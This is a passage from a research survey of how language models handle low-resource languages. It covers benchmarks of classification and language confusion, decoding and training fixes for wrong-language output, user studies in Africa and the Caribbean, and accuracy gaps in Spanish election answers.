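All seven languages have plenty of text. Enomoto and colleagues left out low-resource languages because few have suitable datasets not translated from English, and because native speakers who could refine the instructions were hard to find. Instructions in a low-resource language could work less well than these results suggest, because models are weaker in the language and translations are harder to check.

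Harvan and colleagues compared English and Slovak prompts on newer models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They call Slovak low-resource, although it has far more text than Lingala. On average, the choice of language hardly mattered:

| Task | F1, English prompt | F1, Slovak prompt | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the article about migration? | 0.499 | 0.478 | −0.021 (−0.058 to 0.015) |
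| Does the sentence concern Slovakia? | 0.962 | 0.967 | +0.005 (−0.006 to 0.015) |
| Where did people leave from and go to? | 0.792 | 0.810 | +0.017 (0.003 to 0.033) |

Only the difference in finding locations was statistically significant, and it was small. Some individual models changed much more. With zero-shot prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.771 to 0.886 at finding locations when the prompt was in Slovak. DeepSeek's chat model fell from 0.536 to 0.294 at judging whether an article was about migration.

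The fall in DeepSeek's score is limited evidence, partly because the human annotators often disagreed on that task. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.326, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ten of the 48 reported scores, across several models, were also exactly 0.4709, which suggests that a few articles from the rarer classes accounted for most of the differences. Someone choosing a prompt language for a particular model should still test both languages, since the average across models is a poor guide to any one of them.

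### Labels in fourteen African languages

AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version of AfroBench, covers seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. It varies the language of the text to be classified, whereas the experiments on label drift varied the language of the instruction. Three of the seven are classification tasks. Intent classification sorts requests such as "freeze account" into 40 types. Topic classification assigns a subject to a sentence. In natural language inference, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives accuracy in English, followed by the average for the African languages.

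| Model | Intent | Topic | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% / 84.4% | 89.7% / 84.8% | 88.5% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.6% / 82.5% | 86.8% / 84.9% | 87.0% / 66.5% |
| Llama 4 | 88.9% / 73.9% | 84.8% / 80.6% | 49.2% / 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.6% / 55.2% | 87.3% / 74.2% | 65.5% / 51.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84.0% / 31.4% | 89.3% / 66.6% | 67.8% / 43.7% |

GPT-4.1 lost only 3 points on intent classification, which has 40 possible labels, but 21 points on inference, which has three. A model can often identify a banking request from one or two familiar words, whereas inference depends on how the words relate to each other. A good intent score in Yoruba or Zulu is therefore poor evidence that a model can judge whether two statements in that language conflict.

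On intent, the three open-weight models lost far more than GPT-4.1, from 15 points for Llama 4 to 53 for Gemma 2. On inference, Llama 4 lost only 4 points, but it had scored 49.2% in English, so it had less room to fall. The newer Gemma model did better than the older one of the same size on all three tasks in African languages. Even GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current frontier models may have narrowed the inference gap, as they have the gap on academic questions, but the table cannot show this.

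Some of the low scores probably reflect invalid output. On the benchmark's multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 4 scored 11.2% in English and 15.8% in the African languages, while random guessing among four options would score about 25%. Llama 4 scored 97.6% on the English mathematics questions, so it was presumably capable of a higher score on the knowledge test, and the scoring program may have failed to find an answer in many of its responses.

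Averages also hide large differences between languages. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, topic classification in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic was about as accurate as in English, while Wolof, Luganda and Oromo had the lowest scores. Azime and colleagues compared GPT-4o's topic accuracy with the amount of text in FineWeb2 for the 14 languages and found a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They treat this with caution because there are so few languages, but the relation is much clearer than the one Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found for hallucination rates across 30 languages. One likely reason is that the topic test uses translations of the same sentences in every language, so its difficulty varies less.

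The original AfroBench results are also somewhat inflated, because Ojo and colleagues tried five prompts for most tasks and reported the best score. They did this to avoid penalising a model for an unlucky wording, but a user who writes a single prompt should expect a lower score. GPT-4o was particularly sensitive to wording when detecting hate speech.

In one Yoruba example from that task, a tweet called Igbo people brainless. The correct label was "hate", because the insult was aimed at an ethnic group, but Gemini 1.5 Pro chose "abuse". The prompt had explained the difference between hateful and abusive content, a distinction that Ojo and colleagues say often confuses native speakers too. After seeing five labelled examples, the model chose "hate". Adding labelled examples raised average scores on this task from 63.5 to 69.3 for GPT-4o and from 45.5 to 57.3 for Gemma 2 27B.

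The effect of examples on natural language inference in the African languages varied by model. They raised Gemma 2 27B from 42.8% to 56.0%, left GPT-4o almost unchanged, and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro from 62.0% to 35.9%. Gemini's score with examples is close to the 33% a model would get by giving every pair of sentences the same label, if the three labels were equally common. Gemini may have given most pairs the same label, or it may have produced answers that the scoring program could not read. Counts of each label and of the invalid outputs would show which happened.

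## Tests of whether models answer in the user's language

Scoring programs often mark a reply as wrong because it is in an unexpected language, even when its content is correct. Tests of language confusion check only the language of the reply. They show that recent models seldom use the wrong language when they should reply in a widely written one, although unusual requests still cause many failures. The problem looks much larger in languages such as Fongbe, but the programs that identify languages also make more mistakes with them. Developers can prevent many of these failures by changing how a model picks its next token, but this does not make the answers correct. With one remedy, Llama 3.1 answered in Swahili more often but gave fewer correct answers.

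### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, introduced the standard test. They worked at Cohere, whose Command models were among those they tested. Their benchmark covers 15 languages and two kinds of request:

- Monolingual requests (2,600 prompts). The user writes in one language and expects a reply in it, for example after asking in Chinese how to clean chopsticks.
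- Cross-lingual requests (4,500 prompts). The user asks in English for a reply in another language, for example by ending a long task with "Reply in Turkish".

A reply may be entirely in the wrong language, switch language for a line or two, or contain one stray word. To detect whole replies and lines in the wrong language, the researchers ran fastText, a small language classifier, on every line of more than four words. They found no tool accurate enough for single words, so they used simple rules. They looked for English dictionary words in languages with a non-Latin script, and for characters from another script in Latin-script languages. These rules miss a stray English word in a German reply, because both languages use the Latin script.

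The benchmark has two main scores:

line-level pass rate = replies with no wrong lines / all replies

word-level pass rate = replies with no wrong lines or words / replies with no wrong lines

If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic requests in English and one entirely in Arabic, its line-level pass rate is 1%, but its word-level pass rate is 100% because that rate covers only the Arabic reply. Both measures also grade each reply as pass or fail, so a reply with one line in the wrong language counts the same as a reply wholly in English. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) proposes an alternative measure based on entropy.

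The table gives line-level pass rates.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% |

After instruction tuning, Llama 3 70B never replied wholly in Korean to monolingual Korean requests, although it had kept to Korean 98.8% of the time before tuning. The likely cause is that the instruction data was mostly English. Marchisio and colleagues tested this explanation on an untuned Command R model. English-only instruction data lowered its monolingual pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while a mixture with just 10% multilingual data raised it to 98.3%. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*,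 likewise found severe confusion in Llama 3 8B but almost none in Llama 3.1 8B or in a version of Llama 3 with multilingual tuning.

Harder requests caused more slips. GPT-4o's cross-lingual pass rate was about 97% on simple prompts but 82.1% on complex ones.

### Newer results

*Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested commercial models on translation into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. It used only sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters, so Latin letters in the output were probably a mistake. They appeared in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's translations, 0.50% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's, but in 5.07% of Qwen3-235B's. Qwen3-235B also inserted Chinese or Japanese characters in 2.27% of translations.

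Models fail far more often when the request is unusual. The original benchmark makes all its cross-lingual requests in English. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) adds requests in other languages, such as a French prompt asking for an answer in German. Llama 3.1 8B passed 91.0% of the time on the original benchmark but 33.1% on the ReCoVeR questions, and it often failed by answering in the language of the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context* (Oh, Yoo and Oh, 2025) mixes English and Korean in the same prompt, as bilingual users do. Even leading models frequently replied in an unexpected language.

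None of the tests above covers a language with as little text as Fongbe. Azime and colleagues prompted a model in several African languages, including Fongbe, and used automatic language identification to check its replies. The model answered reliably in Swahili, but it often failed or switched to English when prompted in Fongbe, Sotho, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara. The check does not distinguish language confusion from refusals or misunderstandings.

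*Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) asked Gemini and GPT-4o mini to write texts in Hausa and Fongbe. GlotLID, a language identifier that covers about 2,000 languages, recognised 89% of Gemini's Hausa texts and 100% of GPT-4o mini's as Hausa, but only 63% and 53% of their Fongbe texts as Fongbe. It recognised all of the Fongbe texts Gemini wrote when the prompt set tight constraints, but only 12% of Gemini's Fongbe dialogues. It labelled most of the remaining Fongbe texts as English, Yoruba or French. The models probably did switch to English and French, but the Yoruba labels could be GlotLID's mistakes.

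### Where language identification fails

Some sentences are correct in two languages. "Je to obrovský problém" means "It is a huge problem" in both Czech and Slovak, but most language identifiers assign only one label. Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected such sentences in *CHALIS*, had native speakers or advanced students check them, and ran four identifiers on them. GlotLID labelled 97% of the sentences valid in both Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese, so a model that wrote perfect Galician could fail many checks. Of the sentences valid in both Czech and Slovak, GlotLID labelled 83% as Czech and fastText 38%, so a model's score may depend on which identifier the researchers use.

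Three of the four language identifiers, including fastText, failed completely on Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian, Bulgarian and Macedonian written in Latin letters. If a user typed Russian in Latin letters and the model replied the same way, an automatic test would record language confusion.

Identifiers can also recognise only the languages and scripts in their training data. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the tool had been trained on Serbian only in Cyrillic, so it labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. Ligurian, a language of northern Italy, became what the paper calls a trash bin for text that fitted nowhere else. Version 3 adds a label for text that is not language, and merges Bambara with Dyula because the tool kept confusing them. It still confuses other closely related languages. Of the Twitter users whose posts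 it labelled Bosnian, only 37% wrote in Bosnian; for GlotLID the figure was 17%.

In the original benchmark, all eight models that averaged above 98% on monolingual requests scored lowest in Indonesian, which is very similar to Malay. The models may be weaker in Indonesian, but fastText could also be misclassifying some good Indonesian as Malay.

### Confusion points

A model usually samples its next token from a shortlist of the most probable ones. A confusion point is a step where a token from another language enters that shortlist. Marchisio and colleagues examined 1,500 steps in Command R's replies to Chinese prompts and found nine where it switched to English. The shortlist averaged 3.6 tokens at those steps and 1.6 elsewhere, which suggests that the model switches languages when no single next token is clearly the most probable.

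Zhang and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token would often fail to keep a model in the right language. At confusion points in Qwen3-8B, the wrong-language token ranked first 56.74% of the time, but at least one token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Developers can therefore correct the fault while the model is writing, although these percentages are from one small model and could come from as few as 141 steps.

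Suppose a model is writing a Korean sentence about police entering a yard. The English token "yard" has a probability of 0.5, the Korean word 마당 has 0.3, and another Korean word has 0.2. Always choosing the most probable token gives "yard". If a program removes that token and rescales the rest, 마당 has a probability of 0.6 and the other word 0.4. The model already had a suitable Korean word, so it needs no new vocabulary.

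Zhang and colleagues also found one reason why wrong-language tokens rank so high. A model scores each token by comparing its own internal state *h* with a list of numbers *e* stored for that token:

score = ‖h‖ × ‖e‖ × cos θ

Here ‖h‖ and ‖e‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and θ is the angle between them. A token with a long vector can get the highest score even if its direction fits less well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from scripts other than Latin, Chinese and Japanese. This may explain why Chinese characters appear in a Hebrew sentence, but it cannot explain English words in Chinese text, since both languages have many long vectors.

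### Masking and boosting tokens

The Language Confusion Gate is a small network that Zhang and colleagues attach to an unchanged model. At each step, it uses the model's internal state to predict which groups of tokens are acceptable: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or everything else. It then blocks any Chinese, Japanese or Latin tokens on the model's shortlist of candidates that belong to a group it has predicted to be unacceptable. The researchers trained the gate on the model's own predictions, after correcting for vector length, using about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages.

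The table shows the share of translations with unwanted characters, and the BLEU score for translation quality, before and after they added the gate.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% | 11.3 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% | 13.2 → 13.4 |
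| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 16.9 → 17.1 |

Translation quality did not decline, and accuracy on multilingual knowledge questions changed by less than one point. The main drawback is that the gate also blocks some legitimate mixing, such as English technical terms. On sentences where Latin letters were appropriate in the reference, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing them fell from 46.3% to 25.9%, while 38.4% of the references contained them.

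The gate cannot tell apart languages that share a script. It would not stop a model from answering in French or English instead of Fongbe, because all three use Latin letters.

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) uses a gentler method, adding a constant α to the score of every token in the target language's script. This multiplies the odds of choosing such a token by e^α. In the Korean example, an α of 2 would reduce the probability of "yard" from 0.50 to 0.12, while 마당 would remain one and a half times as likely as the other Korean word. An adaptive version adds the constant only when the most likely token in the target language and the most likely other token have similar probabilities, so the model can still switch languages when the other token is much more likely.

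One study tested Llama 3 8B on news summaries in Russian, Chinese, Japanese, French, Korean, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. When a Korean prompt did not name a language for the summary, 99.6% of replies were in the wrong language. Naming Korean reduced this to 27.3%, and boosting gave 10.4%, slightly better than the 12.4% for a version of the model with multilingual tuning. In Thai, naming the language reduced the rate to 2.3%, and boosting reduced it to zero.

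Summaries produced with boosting had the same word overlap with the references as those produced by naming the language, or slightly more. The simple version of boosting did not slow the model down, but the adaptive version generated about 27% fewer tokens per second. Like the gate, both versions identify tokens by script, so they do little to separate languages that share a script. Llama 3 was also unusually prone to answering in the wrong language, so newer models have less to gain from boosting.

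### Training only at the point of error

Developers can also train the model itself not to slip. Ordinary fine-tuning on whole answers changes much more than the choice of language, so Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, train only on the step where the error occurs:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a program finds the first token in the wrong language.
2. The program takes the 16 most probable tokens at that step. It lets the model continue for three more tokens after each one, since a single character may take several tokens, and checks the result.
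3. Training makes the candidates that led to the wrong language less probable and the others more probable, in proportion to their original probabilities.

The researchers at Samsung SDS applied this to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The table averages the results, without counting English words as errors.

| Training | Replies with no wrong-language words | Accuracy on ten tests |
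|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68% | 58.35% |
| Fine-tuning on whole answers | 99.14% | 50.71% |
| Preference training on whole answers (DPO) | 98.31% | 55.94% |
| Token-level training (TLPO) | 99.19% | 58.08% |

Token-level training removed about three-quarters of the failures with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers also counted every English word as an error, the pass rate increased from 63.27% to 77.59%, but accuracy fell by about two points. A strict ban on English may therefore be a poor goal for languages whose speakers routinely use English terms.

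Seven of the ten accuracy tests were in English, so the averages mainly show that the models kept their general abilities. Choo and colleagues note that their method does not address whether answers are factually valid.

### Right language, wrong answer

Sterz and colleagues measured both the language of the answers and their correctness. Their method, ReCoVeR, adds a vector for the desired language to the model's internal state. To find each language's vector, they ran translations of the same sentences through the model, averaged its internal states for each language, and subtracted the average over all languages, which removes most of what the sentences have in common. If the prompt is in French and the answer should be in German, the method adds the German vector and subtracts the French one. A second version, ReCoVeR+, learns from 4,400 examples how best to combine the vectors.

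The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt and the requested answer were in different languages. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an answer counted as correct only if it was also in the requested language.

| Requested language | Right language: original / ReCoVeR / ReCoVeR+ | Correct: original / ReCoVeR / ReCoVeR+ |
|---|---|---|
| German | 36.7% / 96.8% / 97.1% | 22.1% / 34.9% / 51.1% |
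| Turkish | 36.7% / 96.5% / 95.0% | 17.1% / 21.3% / 35.6% |
| Basque | 48.1% / 92.1% / 94.0% | 16.2% / 13.7% / 23.9% |
| Swahili | 38.6% / 72.4% / 69.4% | 22.2% / 13.1% / 25.8% |
| Average of eight languages | 33.1% / 93.7% / 91.4% | 16.6% / 25.4% / 40.6% |

In Swahili, the simpler version nearly doubled the share of answers in the right language, but the share of correct answers fell by nine percentage points. Taken at face value, the share of answers that were in Swahili but wrong rose from 16% to 59%, so a Swahili speaker would understand more of the replies but be misled more often.

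These figures are approximate. For Gemma 2, the table lists more correct Swahili answers than total Swahili answers, which the scoring rule should make impossible, so GPT-4o and the language identifier must have disagreed about some replies. Accuracy fell only for Llama. The same method raised both measures in Swahili and Basque for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. ReCoVeR+ raised both for Llama too, although its training examples included neither language.

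The earlier method in *Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-time Intervention* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also changes internal states, but it reduced accuracy more clearly. When Sterz and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 on questions that had to be answered in the language they were asked in, the share of answers in the right language rose from 94.5% to 95.7%, but accuracy fell from 64.4% to 52.8%.

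Correct answers in the wrong language can inflate a measured hallucination rate. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, asked five small models from 2023 and 2024 the same 500 English trivia questions with and without a Hindi sentence in front. The sentence was a request to ignore it as irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B still used Hindi script in 58% of its answers, for example when naming Colombia or Oregon.

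The researchers counted any answer that neither matched the English reference nor admitted ignorance as a hallucination. On that measure, Llama's rate rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. They then read the answers in Hindi script. Of the 148 questions Llama had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, 120 still had a correct answer. Reclassifying those 120 lowered the rate to 47.0%, so most of the apparent increase came from a change of language. The corrected rate may be somewhat too low, because some of the 120 may have been among the roughly one quarter of all Hindi-script answers that had already matched the reference.

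## Judgements by native speakers and observations of chatbots in use

A language identifier can confirm that a reply is in Yoruba, but not that a Yoruba teacher could use it. People who judged or used real systems found faults that automatic tests rarely measure, such as nonsensical lesson plans and voting instructions that omit a deadline. Their reports show that such faults occur and whom they can harm, but most are based on small samples or on cases that someone happened to notice, so they cannot show how common the faults are.

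### Seven free chatbots in five languages

In *Currently Available GenAI-Powered Large Language Models and Low-Resource Languages*, Chaka (2024) asked seven free chatbots to write a lesson in isiZulu, Sesotho, Yoruba, Māori and Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous language of eastern Canada. The topic was "Southern multilingualism", a scholarly term associated with the many languages of the Global South. The prompt also asked for teaching aids, a class activity, an assignment and a tip about AI language models. Only the name of the language changed between prompts, and an English version served as a comparison.

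The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, GroqChat, Perplexity and YouChat, as they stood in March and April 2024. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GroqChat on Llama 3 8B, so the results describe models that are more than two years old. Chaka kept the first response each time and never asked again, which gave 35 attempts in the five languages:

| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Entirely in the requested language | 11 |
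| Sesotho mixed with Setswana and Sepedi words | 1 |
| In the requested language, with an English translation | 2 |
| Partly in the requested language, often only headings and key terms | 9 |
| Entirely in English | 11 |
| Refusal | 1 |

Claude produced five of the 11 responses that were entirely in the requested language, including the only one in Mi'kmaq. The refusal came from Gemini, which answered the isiZulu request with a message that it was still learning languages.

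The responses in the right language were often the worst. ChatGPT's isiZulu lesson was titled (in translation) "Freedom Lesson: Writing in Zulu About South Africa". Claude's Yoruba lesson mentioned the southern states of the USA and, in Google's translation, "hellish diseases". Perplexity's Sesotho lesson repeated one meaningless section under ten other headings. When a chatbot ignored the instruction and wrote in English, the lesson was usually coherent and on topic. Those lessons, and arguably Gemini's refusal, would have been more useful to a teacher than several pages of nonsense.

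Chaka judged the responses alone, without a panel of speakers, and used Google Translate and three other tools to put them into English. This is a serious weakness because translation tools can fail in the same languages as chatbots. Google Translate misidentified the Mi'kmaq lesson as Quechua, a language of Peru, and produced a made-up translation. A phrase such as "over-ability utilisation of loudspeakers", from the Māori lesson, could therefore come from an error by the chatbot, the translation tool or both. The evidence is stronger for Yoruba, where three tools all produced nonsense from Claude's lesson, and for Sesotho, where the criticism concerns particular words in YouChat's lesson, *ga* and *go*, which hardly ever occur in Sesotho.

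The paper classes the isiZulu, Sesotho and Yoruba examples as factuality hallucinations. The label fits the American states in the Yoruba lesson, but much of the other output was too garbled to mislead anyone who reads the language.

The prompt may also have made the chatbots look worse. "Southern multilingualism" is an obscure topic, and a model could reasonably take "southern" to mean the southern USA. A lesson on fractions might have gone better. The English lessons were good, so the topic alone does not explain the failures, but it may have made the task harder in languages the chatbots already handled poorly. One response per chatbot and language is too few to rank the chatbots or estimate a failure rate, but the results are reasonable evidence that several popular chatbots of early 2024 could fail completely at an ordinary teaching task in these languages.

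Other reports from the time are consistent with this. In April 2024, The Atlantic's *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* reported that a popular AI model had described Fon, another name for Fongbe, as "a fictional language". The writer tried it and got the same result.

Newer models are better in at least some of these languages. Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English on multiple-choice questions, but choosing an answer is easier than writing a lesson. Progress in writing has been uneven, as the gap between Hausa and Fongbe translations showed. *Multi-Hall-SA*, by Ralethe and Buys, provides a newer test that includes isiZulu and Sesotho. Its wrong dates, names, numbers and places are synthetic, so it can measure whether a detector finds such errors but not how often a chatbot makes them. None of these tests covers Mi'kmaq.

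### Which language people choose

Many speakers of a low-resource language also speak a better-resourced one, and may use that with a chatbot instead. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, observed this in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a Creole language called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. The two islands also use different spelling systems for the Creole.

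The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, then recruited 42 university students between April and June 2026. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first about university and the second about local food and culture. Eighteen students talked to GPT-5.5 and 24 to Llama 4 Maverick. The students could write in any language and switch whenever they liked.

English dominated both conversations, although it was not the students' main language in any other part of their lives. When asked which language they preferred, 74% chose the Creole for family and 83% for friends, 60% chose Dutch for university, and 67% chose English for AI.

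On average, students wrote 15% of their messages in the Creole or Spanish in the first conversation and 24% in the second. The increase was not statistically significant for the whole group, but it was among the GPT-5.5 users, whose share rose from 3% to 22%. The Llama users stayed at about 24%. The researchers did not assign the models at random, so this is not evidence of a difference between the models. The university conversation always came first, so the students may have switched more in the second one because they were used to the chatbot by then, not because of the topic.

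The preference for English has several possible causes. The chatbot always opened in English, and people tend to follow the language of whoever starts the conversation. Bush and colleagues also suggest that students may have expected poor results in the Creole. Students who rated themselves as more familiar with AI switched languages less often, which would fit that explanation, but the analysis covered only 35 people and was exploratory. The students did not report feeling less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person.

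Their expectations would have been partly right. The researchers had instructed both models to reply in the language of the student's latest message, but the models sometimes didn't. One student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, got a reply in Spanish, and responded in English: "Speak Papiamentu!" Another wrote two words of Dutch, got a reply that mixed languages, and answered in English that the question made no sense to them.

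Such mismatches preceded only a small share of the students' switches, but they may still have been common, because the researchers looked for causes only where a student changed language. If a student ignored a Spanish reply and carried on in the Creole, the analysis would have missed the mismatch. The main benchmark for language confusion would also miss this kind of failure, since it uses single requests rather than conversations in which the right language changes between turns.

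Only 13 of the students' 479 messages mixed languages. Some users may still want a chatbot that can mix languages, but it has to do so well. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) gave people a map task to complete with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the mixing was predictable. They enjoyed it less and did worse at it when the chatbot mixed at random or produced phrases that bilingual speakers do not use, such as "la fork". Spanish and English are among the best-resourced languages in the world, and a model has far fewer examples of speakers mixing Dutch with Papiamentu.

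### What users expect

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) is the largest survey of users' difficulties. It covers 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, 385 of whom gave answers that could be classified. The table shows how many had encountered each kind of problem.

| Problem | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Cultural or linguistic misfit | 51.9% |
| Poor fit with local connections, devices or data costs | 43.1% |
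| Unreliable, poorly supported or locally irrelevant answers | 33.8% |
| A way of interacting that did not suit the user | 14.0% |

The first category is broad, covering misheard accents, trouble with dialects and mixed languages, Western assumptions, and a judgemental tone that does not suit local manners. The survey therefore shows that misfit is a common experience, but not how much of it comes from language. It also counts people rather than answers, so someone who met one bad answer in a year would count the same as someone who met one every day.

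Among users who reported unreliable answers, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. Checking takes time and uses mobile data. It can resolve doubts about a date, for example, but it does not help when the model fails to understand a user's dialect.

Surveys and interviews may also miss the people whom AI serves worst. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) interviewed workers in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses between July and October 2023. It recruited them through professional networks and held the interviews in English. It acknowledges that it may not have fully captured how people write prompts in local languages. Participants had to be recent users, so someone who had given up on a chatbot because it could not handle their language would not have qualified.

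Smaller studies give a better idea of what people want. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), three participants had trouble writing detailed prompts in English at first and were more comfortable in their native languages because they could express feelings more easily. But four, more than half the group, managed well in short or ungrammatical English. They valued not having to write correctly and were surprised by how much the chatbot understood. One participant could not understand some of the English words in the replies.

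Speakers of a dialect may want the same tolerance. Black Americans interviewed for *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) expected writing tools to understand African American English, and complained that automatic corrections changed their meaning. One participant described other people who were uncomfortable using the dialect with ChatGPT, though they used it in text messages. English has more text than any other language, so a large supply of text does not guarantee that a model will serve all of a language's speakers.

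Accuracy is a concern in mid-sized languages too. For *Multilingualism and AI*, Tsvetkova and Stoicheva interviewed ten educators and researchers about ChatGPT and BgGPT, a model made for Bulgarian. The interviewees generally found AI useful for saving time and for translation, but worried about inaccuracies and the dominance of English-language content. Ten interviews are too few to show how widely Bulgarian teachers share these concerns.

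### Machine-written text in small languages

Bad output can also reach people who have never used a chatbot. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text.

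These figures measure how much text came from machines, not how much of it was wrong. They are still worrying because Wikipedia supplies a large part of the training text for many small languages. A model trained on a bad translation may repeat its mistakes, and someone may then post that output online. Machine-written articles could also distort studies that check answers against Wikipedia. The 30-language study of hallucination is one of these, although its choice of collaboratively edited articles reduces the risk.

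Language-learning books are a clearer case of harm. In December 2024, the Montreal Gazette reported on AI-generated books for learners of Abenaki, an Indigenous language of north-eastern North America. Smithsonian magazine's *Can AI Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* says the books were for sale on Amazon and contained wrong translations and words that are not Abenaki. Amazon removed a Plains Cree book after a journalist contacted the company, according to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*.

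In October 2024, linguists at the University of Alberta discussed a Cree book full of gibberish in ALTLab's *AI* (2024). One of them asked ChatGPT for the ten most common Cree verbs, with definitions and example sentences, and it produced a list. The linguist feared that asking for 1,000 verbs instead might be enough to fill a book, in any language. This shows that making such a book would take little skill or knowledge of Cree, though it does not prove how anyone made the one on sale.

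Beginners are the least able to spot invented words. In Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, language coordinator McLeod-Shabogesic points out that learners later have to unlearn what books containing invented words taught them. The First Peoples' Cultural Council (FPCC), a Canadian organisation that supports Indigenous languages, argued in June 2026 that false information does disproportionate harm where few fluent speakers are alive. A learner of a language with millions of speakers will soon hear the right word from someone else, but if the language has only a few dozen speakers, the book may be the learner's only source.

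FPCC also reports that US federal emergency services issued unintelligible information in Alaska Native languages. People believe that AI translated it, but this is unconfirmed. As with the Fongbe translations in earlier tests, readers would notice that something was wrong, but an official who did not know the language could send the message without noticing. Readers would then lack instructions in an emergency, even if nobody believed anything false.

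### Election questions in English and Spanish

Few observations of current chatbots include error rates. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, did report them in a study of US election information. The study compared English with Spanish, one of the world's best-resourced languages, so it can show whether plentiful text is enough to make chatbots as accurate in another language as they are in English.

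de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June 2026, with web search enabled. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states, in both languages, after consulting current and former election officials. This gave 1,800 responses. Before marking them, the researchers compiled full answers from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model then flagged possible faults, and seven analysts decided whether each response was accurate and complete, incomplete or unclear, outdated, or wrong.

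Overall, 71% of the English responses were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The table gives the percentages for each model.

| Model | English | Spanish | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% | over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% | 24 |
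| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% | 23 |

Outdated or wrong responses rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, which accounts for about six points of the 16-point gap. The other ten came from responses that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot for someone without identification. When asked in Spanish whether voters could vote by mail, the models gave a full and correct answer only 42% of the time, 35 points less often than in English.

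A test that counts only false statements would miss most of the gap between the Spanish and English responses, because an omission of this kind is not a hallucination. The Spanish responses were about as long as the English ones, so comparing lengths would not have revealed the gap either. Literal translation also caused problems, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

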